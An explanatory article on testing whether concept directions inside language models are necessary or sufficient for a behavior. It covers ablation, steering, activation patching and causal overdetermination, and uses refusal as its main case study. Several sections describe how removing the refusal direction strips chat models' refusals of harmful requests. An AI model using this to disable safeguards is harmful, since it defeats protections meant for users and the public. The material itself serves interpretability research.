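# Necessity and Sufficiency Tests of Concept Directions in Language Models

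## What do the two tests do, and what do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here?

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Researchers often find that a concept such as sentiment, truth or refusal corresponds to one direction in the space of these numbers, but this is only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, they remove it or add it. They call the direction necessary if removing it stops a behavior, and sufficient if adding it starts the behavior. Both terms mean much less here than in logic, and how much less depends on how the direction is removed or added.

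### Directions in the residual stream

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it back to them. The running vector at each token is called the *residual stream*, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream's value after the last layer. Here, an *activation* is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer.

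Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The coordinate axes have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a concept to sit on a single coordinate. A *concept direction* is a vector in this space, usually a mixture of many coordinates, whose component seems to track a concept. The component is a single number that measures how far an activation extends along the direction.

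The simplest way to find a candidate is to subtract averages. Collect prompts that involve the concept and prompts that do not, record the activations at some layer, and compute

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

This is the *difference-in-means direction*. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction for every layer and every token position after the instruction. They kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in separate validation prompts with little other change to the model.

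Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and activations average (8, 4) on prompts with the concept and (5, 0) on prompts without it. The difference-in-means direction is then v = (8, 4) − (5, 0) = (3, 4).

The other usual method is to train a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation h and predicts that the concept is present when the result is above zero. The weight vector w then serves as the direction. The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the second coordinate in the example varies widely from prompt to prompt for unrelated reasons, while the first hardly varies within each group. A good classifier will rely on the first coordinate and give a direction close to (1, 0), but the difference in means will still be (3, 4).

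A probe's accuracy measures how well an outside classifier can detect the concept. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that high probe accuracy shows neither that the model uses the information nor that the probed vector is necessary or sufficient for anything. For example, among the directions tested in *Centered Ablation* (2026), a study of removal at the last layer, the one that separated the classes best was the least effective to remove.

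### The two interventions

*Activation addition*, also called steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

For a typical activation without the concept, h = (5, 0), setting α = 1 gives (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (8, 4), the average activation with the concept. Setting α = 2 gives (11, 8), well beyond that average.

*Directional ablation* removes whatever component the activation has along the direction. It uses the unit vector v̂, which is v divided by its own length. Here v has length 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The formula is

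h′ = h − v̂(v̂ᵀh)

where v̂ᵀh is the dot product of the two vectors, that is, the component of h along v̂. Take a typical activation with the concept, h = (8, 4). Its component is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8. Ablation subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The new component is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, as it should be.

Ablation sets an activation's component along v̂ to zero, which is different from reversing addition. Reversing the addition would take (8, 4) to (5, 0), the average activation without the concept. Ablation takes it to (3.2, −2.4) instead, because the average activation without the concept has a component of 3 along v̂, not zero. Ablation also takes (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4). It moves activations by different amounts and removes their differences along v̂, whereas addition moves them all by the same amount and preserves all the differences between them.

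The sign of the vector also matters only for addition. Replacing v with −v makes addition push the activation the opposite way but doesn't change the result of ablation, so ablation cannot show which end of the axis represents the concept. Even when ablation has set the component along v to zero, other directions may still carry the concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports cases where a newly trained probe reads the concept as well as before ablation.

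The two tests also differ in where they intervene. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer, at all token positions. They ablate at every layer and every position, because a later layer could otherwise write the component back. They do this twice within each layer, once before the attention step (which moves information between tokens) and once after it, so a model with 80 layers gets 160 edits per token, compared with one for the addition. The choice of where to intervene greatly affects the result. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) notes that adding the refusal direction at one token causes refusal, while removing it at that same token suppresses refusal only weakly.

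*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) ablates by default only in the middle third of the model's layers. For addition, it tries many layers and strengths on validation prompts and keeps the best setting. This search is a reasonable way to find out what steering can do, but ablation had no such search, so any comparison of the two scores should take that difference into account.

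Addition also requires choosing a *dose*, α. The effect of a given α depends on the length of v and on how large the activations are. Arditi and colleagues use α = 1 with the unscaled difference in means, so their push equals the natural gap between harmful and harmless prompts. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which steers a model that answers questions about images, states the dose as a fraction of the average length of the activations being edited, so that a given α means the same relative push at every layer. In the example above, adding v once to (5, 0) is a push of 100 percent of the activation's length, which seems large, but it only covers the ordinary distance between the two groups of prompts. Comparing a push with natural variation is the more informative way to judge whether it is artificial.

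### Different prompts, and a change in rate

The two tests need different prompts. Ablating a direction can only reduce a behavior on prompts that normally elicit it, and adding the direction can only induce the behavior on prompts that normally don't. To test refusal, Arditi and colleagues therefore ablate the direction on 100 harmful instructions, which models normally refuse, and add it on 100 harmless ones, which they normally answer.

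In each case the result is a change in how often the behavior occurs:

- Effect of ablation = rate without the edit − rate with the direction removed, on prompts that elicit the behavior.
- Effect of addition = rate with the direction added − rate without the edit, on prompts that do not.

The result of a test can depend on what counts as the behavior. Arditi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". If an edit makes the model incoherent, that measure can count it as no longer refusing, which is one reason they also score responses with a classifier that detects harmful content. Wang and colleagues count an intervention as a success only if the response changes in the intended way and is still coherent.

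Some studies do not measure the model's output. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) also tests sufficiency by injecting features into neutral inputs, and necessity by removing them from inputs that contain the relation. But it measures the effect on a probe's decision, so "necessary" there means necessary for that decision, and the paper makes no causal claim about the tokens the model would produce.

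### What the two words claim

In logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q holds whenever P does, and Q is then necessary for P. Grace Lindsay gives the standard example in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter: being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, and being unmarried is necessary, but not sufficient, for being a bachelor. Such claims don't come in degrees, and a single counterexample refutes them.

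No experiment on a concept direction supports a claim of that kind. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a direction cut the number of responses with an unwanted behavior from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50. Read logically, any one of those nine proves that the direction was not necessary. Read as an experiment, the result is decent evidence that most of the behavior depended on the direction in that setting. The experimental words are a matter of degree, and they come with conditions attached:

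- A direction is *necessary* for a behavior if the behavior stops or weakens when the direction is removed, on stated prompts and under a stated intervention.
- A direction is *sufficient* for a behavior if the behavior starts or strengthens when the direction is added, on stated prompts and at a stated dose.

A claim like "this direction is necessary for refusal" is incomplete because whether it is true depends on the conditions. Wang and colleagues found that a single direction controlled the refusals that come from a model's safety training. But even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction told the model to decline everything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses more careful wording, in which ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution" and steering suggests sufficiency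 "in a context".

Biologists have already debated these terms. They silence a gene or a group of neurons to test necessity and activate it to test sufficiency. Some 3,500 papers a year use the phrase "necessary and sufficient", according to Nature's *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, call this a misapplication of logic. Biologists often describe the fruit-fly gene *eyeless* as necessary and sufficient for a retina, for example, even though a retina needs other genes too. Yoshihara and Yoshihara object mainly to "sufficient". In a passage quoted in The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), they argue that an artificial activation may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to carry it out. They would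 prefer "indispensable and inducing", or better still a full statement of what each experiment leaves open. Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, adds that a stimulation experiment establishes what is enough for the scientist to evoke a behavior, not what is enough for the animal to produce it, and that most such claims hold only on average, over many trials and individuals.

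Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand, never as a definition. It stands for the results of two experiments done under different conditions, one that removes a function and one that adds it. This seems the right way to read it for concept directions too. A weaker form of the critics' worry still applies, because readers cannot work out what the shorthand stands for when a paper omits the prompts, the layers or the dose.

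On the experimental reading, passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make this point about a related technique, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They distinguish activations that are "sufficient to restore" a behavior from those "necessary to maintain" it, and say that neither property implies the other. Neuroscience has a well-known example of the same split. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories, and anyone relying on those studies alone might have missed that activating it can be sufficient.

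Each test has two possible results, so together they give four possible outcomes. Assigning a direction to one of these outcomes requires a threshold for how large a change must be to count, and the same direction can have different outcomes on different prompts or at different intervention strengths.

| Outcome | Direction removed, on prompts that normally elicit the behavior | Direction added, on prompts that normally do not |
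|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Behavior stops or weakens | Behavior starts or strengthens |
| Necessary only | Behavior stops or weakens | Little or no change |
| Sufficient only | Little or no change | Behavior starts or strengthens |
| Neither | Little or no change | Little or no change |

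## Why can the two tests disagree?

The two tests can disagree about a direction even when both experiments are done correctly, because a behavior usually depends on several inputs. If the behavior needs all of them, removing one stops it, but adding one while the others are absent does nothing. If any one of them is enough, adding one starts the behavior, but removing one while the others are present does nothing.

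### A unit with two inputs

A simple model is a unit with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. Input a stands for the concept direction under test, and b for whatever else affects the behavior. The unit fires, meaning the behavior occurs, when a + b reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 the unit computes AND, because both inputs must be 1 to reach it, and with a threshold of 0.5 it computes OR, because a single 1 is enough. An additive unit has no threshold and outputs the sum.

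To test ablation, start with both inputs present and set a to 0. To test addition, start with neither and add 1 to a.

| Unit | Ablation: a goes from 1 to 0 while b = 1 | Addition: a goes from 0 to 1 while b = 0 | Input a is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (fires at a + b ≥ 1.5) | Sum falls from 2 to 1, and the unit stops firing | Sum rises from 0 to 1, and the unit stays off | Necessary only |
| OR (fires at a + b ≥ 0.5) | Sum falls from 2 to 1, and the unit still fires | Sum rises from 0 to 1, and the unit starts firing | Sufficient only |
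| Additive (outputs a + b) | Output falls from 2 to 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Partly both |

The rows have the same sums and differ only in what the unit does with them. The two tests agree only in the additive case, where each shows half of the total effect.

These results also depend on how much is added and on the starting inputs. If both inputs to the AND unit are 0, adding 2 to a brings the sum to 2, so the unit fires and a looks sufficient. But a never exceeds 1 naturally, and the extra 1 only replaces the missing b. Steering experiments do use large additions; *Does the Model Use the Feature?* describes a published one that adds a vector about twice as long as the activation. Adding 1 to a also makes the unit fire if b is already present, since the sum goes from 1 to 2. This keeps a within its natural range and correctly shows that a is sufficient when b is present, but it would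 be a mistake to report the result without mentioning b.

Ablation can mislead in the same two ways. In the OR unit, if a = 1 and b = 0, removing a turns the unit off, so a looks necessary. If both inputs are 1, removing too much of a has the same result, because setting a to −1 brings the sum to 0, which is below the threshold. Directional ablation can remove too much by accident, because it sets the component to zero, which may be below its normal value on prompts without the concept, as in the earlier worked example.

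An input can even fail both tests and still contribute. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half of one. Jane's half is not necessary, because Julie's dose kills Bob anyway, and it is not sufficient, because half a dose doesn't kill. Yet if Julie had given only half, Jane's half would have been necessary to kill him. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count Jane as a cause because she contributed to the death. Whether or not Jane counts as a cause, a direction in the "neither" row may still contribute something that matters when other inputs are weaker.

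### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching avoids artificial doses by taking the new value from a real prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways to do it, which can be illustrated with a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted one, "The Louvre is in". *Noising* runs the model on the clean prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, to see whether the answer "Rome" breaks. *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted prompt and writes in the clean value, to see whether "Rome" comes back. Noising resembles ablation, and denoising resembles addition. Noising and denoising still disagree, so large doses cannot be the whole explanation.

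Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate why the two tests can disagree with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (one of the units that make up a layer's attention step) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron responds to the combination of the two words by raising the score for "Prize". No other component affects this score, and the corrupted prompts are random words.

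Noising shows that the embeddings (the words' initial vectors), the head's output and the neuron's output are all necessary. With denoising, only the neuron restores "Prize". Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but the neuron still gets a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves the head copying a random word. "Nobel" and "Peace" are the two inputs of an AND, so neither is enough alone. The neuron comes after the AND, so its clean value already reflects both inputs, and restoring it is enough even when everything upstream is still corrupted.

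A component may therefore pass the sufficiency test just because it comes late in the computation. Passing does not show that the earlier steps are unnecessary, and the same caution applies to a concept direction taken from a late layer. The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. If only the first word changes, so that the prompt is a random word followed by "Peace", one input of the AND is already present and restoring the head is enough, as in the toy unit with b = 1.

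The gap between the two results has a simple formula. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the toy unit, write Y(a, b) for the output, counting firing as 1:

- Noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)
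- Denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- Interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the additive unit. Components of a real model can fall anywhere between AND and OR, so these two are best thought of as the ends of a scale.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the interaction disappears when the later layers respond linearly to the change, and that it tends to be small when the two prompts are alike. They ranked the attention heads of several models by each effect and compared the rankings. On a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word, the rankings in GPT-2 small, an early language model, were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15 on indirect object identification, a task where the model must complete a sentence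 such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Results from the grammar task alone could therefore suggest that the choice of test hardly matters.

### Which inputs each method can recover

Researchers who map circuits want to find every component that takes part, but either test alone can miss some, depending on how the components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that noising recovers all the inputs of AND gates but not all those of OR gates, while denoising does the reverse. Both recover all the inputs of additive gates.

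The proof covers each gate separately, assuming that it feeds directly into the output. In an OR gate with inputs A₁ and A₂, noising either input alone changes nothing because the other is still clean. Under denoising, both inputs start out corrupted, so restoring either one switches the gate on. In an AND gate, corrupting either input switches the gate off, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. In an additive gate, changing either input always changes the sum, so noising and denoising each find both inputs.

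The inputs a search finds at the difficult gate depend on the search method. A greedy search tests the inputs in order and leaves each discarded input corrupted. When noising an OR gate, it first corrupts A₁, which doesn't change the output, so it discards A₁. Corrupting A₂ as well makes the output collapse, so it keeps A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead. Methods that estimate each input's effect with all the others intact find neither input. This helps explain why repeated searches for the same circuit can give different answers. Chen and colleagues found that combining noising and denoising made the results more consistent.

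Combining the two tests also sorts connections into three types. A connection is labeled AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. But the labels depend on the cutoffs. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections get labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore have both searches keep the same number of connections.

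Concept directions show both kinds of disagreement. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* studies a direction that separates names a model knows from names it doesn't. It swaps the direction's value between matched questions, at the last token of the name, and measures how often the model declines to answer. Llama 3.1 8B looks like the OR case. Installing the "unknown" value in questions about known names reproduced 0.89 of the natural difference in declining, but removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 0.07. Gemma 2 2B looks more like the AND case, with 0.27 for installing and 0.61 for removing.

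The labels describe the results, not the mechanism. Llama may contain other copies of the information, for instance at other tokens, that were active all along, or later components may have compensated for the loss after the edit. Philosophers of causation distinguish these two cases by name.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Ablation is a version of what philosophers call the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers take this test for granted and that the test systematically misses certain causes.

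In his example, which is a standard one, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, the rocks hit at the same time, and the bottle shatters. Either rock would have broken the bottle alone, so by the but-for test neither throw caused it to break, which is hard to accept. This is called *overdetermination*, where an effect has several causes at once, each enough to produce it alone. In a network, two neurons might each be able to push a third close to its maximum, so that having both adds very little. A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time would then dismiss them both.

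Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw alone broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it, because Billy's rock would have hit. This is *preemption*, in which one cause acts and prevents another from acting. Language models have an equivalent in backup heads, which do little until other heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that until those heads fail, a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component.

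Ablating and adding one cause at a time cannot show whether Billy's rock missed or both rocks hit. In both cases, either throw alone would break the bottle, and canceling either one would not save it. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) borrow a third experiment from the philosophical literature that can distinguish the cases. It keeps Billy's rock doing whatever it actually did and removes Suzy's throw. If Billy's rock actually missed, it still misses and the bottle survives, so removing Suzy's throw now changes the outcome. If both rocks actually hit, Billy's still hits and the bottle still breaks. In a model, this means holding later components at their original values during the ablation so that they cannot compensate.

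Mueller advises researchers to ablate a component when it is active, inject it when it is not, and keep it if either edit changes the behavior. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, relies on steering instead of ablation because redundancy so often hides the effect of removing one feature. That is a reasonable response to OR, but with AND, steering at a natural dose will miss an input that works only in combination with another, and steering at a large dose may make the same input look sufficient by itself.

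Mueller considers the objection that networks are continuous, so even a redundant cause should leave a small trace. He replies that researchers then apply a cutoff to the size of the effect, which turns the answer back into yes or no. Another objection is that missing a few causes is tolerable. He replies that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements to show which kinds those would be.

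He also concedes that, as of 2024, preemption was known in large language models but nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, and that the effects of different components usually add up. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that overdetermination is ubiquitous in neural networks.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides some of the missing measurements. Yavuz gave three small models two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer, Scar, is reached through Simba. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from an easier question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba instead of Scar. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases,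 he found two subsets with no neurons in common that each caused the switch on its own.

Yet the neurons' effects were close to additive. The two findings are compatible because an answer changes only when the summed effects outweigh the model's original preference, which acts as a threshold. Non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases where that preference was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, and he identified the subsets from the models' scores without checking the generated text. The experiment also shows only that there were redundant ways to change an answer, not that the original answer had redundant causes. Still, the pattern matches the toy unit, in which additive inputs behave like OR when the threshold is low and more like AND when it is high. The same direction could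 therefore pass different tests on an easy prompt and a hard one.

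## What is the evidence that one direction controls refusal?

Refusal is the standard example of a behavior that one direction controls, because in many chat models a single vector passes both the necessity and sufficiency tests. Arditi and colleagues made this claim, and it has held up fairly well for refusals of harmful requests. But researchers have since found other directions that also seem to control refusal. That is puzzling, because if one direction is enough to cause refusal, removing a different one shouldn't stop it.

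### The original experiment

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a direction using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, then ran the necessity and sufficiency tests on new prompts. Removing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, removing it cut refusals of harmful instructions from 95 percent to 1 percent.

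An earlier forum post by the same team, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes a slightly different sufficiency test. It sets the component along the direction to c, its average value on harmful prompts:

h′ = h − v̂(v̂ᵀh) + c v̂

In the earlier worked example, c is 8. The typical harmless activation (5, 0) has a component of 3, so it gains 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and ends at (8, 4), as it does under addition. The methods differ only for less typical activations, because setting the component to c makes it the same for every prompt, while addition preserves the differences between prompts. In both methods, the size of the change matches the natural gap between harmful and harmless prompts, so an excessively large change can't explain the result.

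The addition test also works on newer models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, added a difference-in-means vector while three models answered harmless prompts, and identified refusals by their stock phrases. The refusal rate rose from 1 to 100 percent in Gemma 2 2B, from 0 to 97 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 0.5 to 98.5 percent in Qwen 3 8B.

Ablation can also lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a direction that they had trained to leave harmless answers alone lowered it only to 51.4. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to affect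 more than refusal, and some of this side effect seems avoidable.

### A direction chosen for passing both tests

Arditi and colleagues used both tests to choose each direction. For each candidate direction, they measured the probability P that the model's reply would start with a typical refusal opening, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They converted this to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when P is 0.5.

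They discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, candidates whose ablation changed the model's output on harmless prompts too much, and candidates that did not raise the average log-odds on harmless prompts above zero when added. From the rest, they chose the one whose ablation reduced refusal the most. A model with 32 layers and five tokens after the instruction has 160 candidates, and the layer limit leaves about 130.

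The final tests used new prompts, so selecting the direction this way doesn't make the result circular. The search could also have failed, since it covered only a hundred or so candidates in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it found a working direction in all 13 models. Still, the selection limits the claim to "there is a direction that passes both tests". Arditi and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" and leave open what the direction means.

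The experiment therefore can't show how often necessity and sufficiency occur together, because its final results exclude candidates that pass only one test. Such directions exist. Some refusal probes, for instance, steer a model well but have little effect when ablated. To measure how often the two tests disagree, researchers would have to report both scores for every candidate.

The selection rule also treats the two tests differently. It picks the direction that works best for ablation, as long as its addition score passes a threshold. Llama 3 70B's direction barely passed, with a score of 0.126, which corresponds to a probability of about 53 percent. Wang and colleagues' study has the opposite bias because they tuned only addition, so comparing effects across the two studies is risky too.

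### Removal at every layer, addition at one

A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream and reaches the later layers too, so comparing the two interventions by their number of edits overstates the difference between them.

However, ablating the direction at every layer and token removes everything the model writes along it. Some of what the model writes there at layer 5 or layer 25 may have little to do with the component that Arditi and colleagues measured at the selected layer. Their result therefore shows that refusal depends on the direction somewhere in the network, but not that it depends on the component at the selected layer, where they showed that adding the direction was enough to cause refusal.

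A matched pair of tests would remove and add the direction at the same place. Removing it at a single token has only a weak effect, which suggests that in matched tests the direction would look more sufficient than necessary for refusal. This doesn't refute the original claim, but "necessary throughout the network, and sufficient from one layer" is a more accurate summary than "necessary and sufficient".

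### Other directions that control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction instead of searching over candidates. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to reduce three losses. The first is low when removing the vector makes the model answer requests it would have refused, the second when adding the vector makes it refuse harmless requests, and the third when removing the vector leaves its answers to harmless requests unchanged. The training objective therefore includes both the necessity test and the sufficiency test. The resulting directions induced refusal more effectively than the difference in means.

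They then trained several perpendicular vectors together, requiring that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also pass both tests. Such a set of mixtures is a *cone*. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone performed worse, and this decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller models. One plausible reason is that larger models have wider residual streams, which leave more room for perpendicular directions that control refusal.

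A cone contains infinitely many directions, but most of them are similar. Two directions drawn at random from a four-dimensional cone of this kind have an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). The vectors at the cone's edges are perpendicular to each other, and according to Wollschläger and colleagues, they tend to be the first to fail as the cone grows.

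Wang and colleagues asked how many directions are needed to control a behavior. They call a behavior *t-dimensionally steerable* if control improves under both tests as one adds directions up to t, and then levels off. They collected the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then separately used clustering, singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA) to extract one, two, three or five directions from them. One direction was enough for safety refusals. All three methods produced a direction that worked in Qwen2.5 3B, but only clustering and SVD did in Llama 3.1 8B.

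They take this as evidence that distinct directions can work equally well, but they don't report how similar the directions are, and two of the three may be nearly identical. With a single cluster, clustering gives the ordinary difference in means, m. The first SVD direction is the unit vector u that maximizes

(m·u)² + (variance of the differences along u).

When m is large compared with the variance, the best u is close to m. PCA subtracts the mean first, so only the variance term remains, and its first direction can be quite different from m. PCA is the method that failed on Llama. Its success on Qwen is the more interesting result, but we would need a cosine to judge how interesting.

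Five dimensions were not enough for refusals in general contexts, though the results differed between the two models. In Llama, ablating all five had little effect. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made the responses much less coherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry, but the way they computed the directions may also explain the results. They computed the safety directions from prompts and the general directions from finished responses, comparing the last token of a refusal with the last token of a helpful answer to the same question. A direction found this way might describe text that the model has already written rather than the state that leads it to refuse. One reason to suspect this is that in Llama the general directions failed even on plain harmful requests, where a single safety direction works.

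Their other comparison avoids this problem. Removing the safety directions clearly reduces safety refusals, but it did little to stop refusals by a model that had been told to refuse everything. That model is following an instruction, so it would be surprising if its refusals relied entirely on a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The single-direction claim should therefore be read as a claim about safety refusals. The evidence here comes from two fairly small models, with 50 prompts per setting.

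The refusal direction also varies with the kind of prompt. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven difference-in-means directions from different kinds of prompts. Some prompts asked for harmful content, some asked for things the model cannot do, and some were too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

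Adding one of the eleven directions made the model refuse at least 85 percent of the harmless test prompts in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. Both exceptions used the direction from incomplete questions. The prompts were chosen so that each model normally refused half of them. The directions did affect the style of the refusal. For example, when the direction came from questions that treat the model as a person, the model stressed in its refusals that it isn't human.

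The ablation results were very different. The table shows the share of refusals in a mixed set of prompts that disappeared when Joad and colleagues removed one direction at every layer. The last column is for a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of prompts.

| Model | Median of the eleven directions | Best of the eleven | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B Chat | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
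| Llama 3 8B | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Most of these directions are sufficient but not very necessary. The original study also tested Llama 3 8B, and removing one direction there eliminated nearly all refusals. The most similar of the eleven directions here, which came from general safety prompts, eliminated only 14 percent of refusals. The two results are compatible because Joad and colleagues used more varied test prompts and estimated each direction from 32 prompts per class instead of 128. Together, they show how much a direction's necessity for refusal depends on which refusals one tests. They also show that ablation at every layer doesn't stop refusal simply by damaging the model, since ablating any of the eleven directions would then have worked.

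### How can several directions each be necessary?

The two-input unit from the previous section shows why the cone result is strange. Suppose refusal occurs when a + b reaches a threshold, and each input is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Each input is necessary only if the threshold is above 1, so that one input alone falls short, but sufficient only if the threshold is 1 or lower. No threshold can therefore make each input both necessary and sufficient. If several directions pass both tests, either they aren't separate inputs or the edits go beyond natural values.

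Overlap between the refusal directions accounts for much of what Joad and colleagues found. Suppose each type of refusal has a direction rᵢ = c + sᵢ, where c is common to all types and sᵢ is specific to type i. If c and all the sᵢ have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, then any two of the directions have a cosine of 0.5, which is in the middle of the observed range.

Adding any rᵢ adds the whole of c, so each direction can cause refusal. Now remove rᵢ from an activation for another type of refusal, c + sⱼ. The projection takes away half of rᵢ and leaves

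½c + sⱼ − ½sᵢ.

Half of the common part remains, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. The average of all eleven directions is c + (s₁ + … + s₁₁)/11. The specific parts nearly average out, so removing this average from c + sⱼ eliminates c. This geometry predicts that every direction works when added, that most fail when removed, and that the mixed direction works in both tests.

It also predicts that removing a direction should stop refusals of its own type. Joad and colleagues report something like this for the safety direction. Removing it made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent on other types. That result is hard to reconcile with the table, where removing the same direction eliminated only 2 to 14 percent of refusals overall.

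Joad and colleagues looked for the common part directly with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small core of features shared by all types of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few types. The cosines may overstate how alike the directions are, because nearly all of them were computed against the same set of harmless prompts, and any peculiarity of that set affects every direction computed from it. The success of the mixed direction is therefore better evidence for a common part than the cosines are.

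Perpendicular directions have no common part, so overlap cannot explain why they work, but they can still affect the same component later in the model. Suppose that component computes the sum of an activation's two coordinates. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the sum by 1, so the component's output is the same in both cases, even though the two vectors are perpendicular.

Cheng and colleagues found strong evidence that the same model components read different steering vectors. They compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors they trained by different methods. The cosines between the three were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that carries the effect of steering. They tested each circuit by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its normal value.

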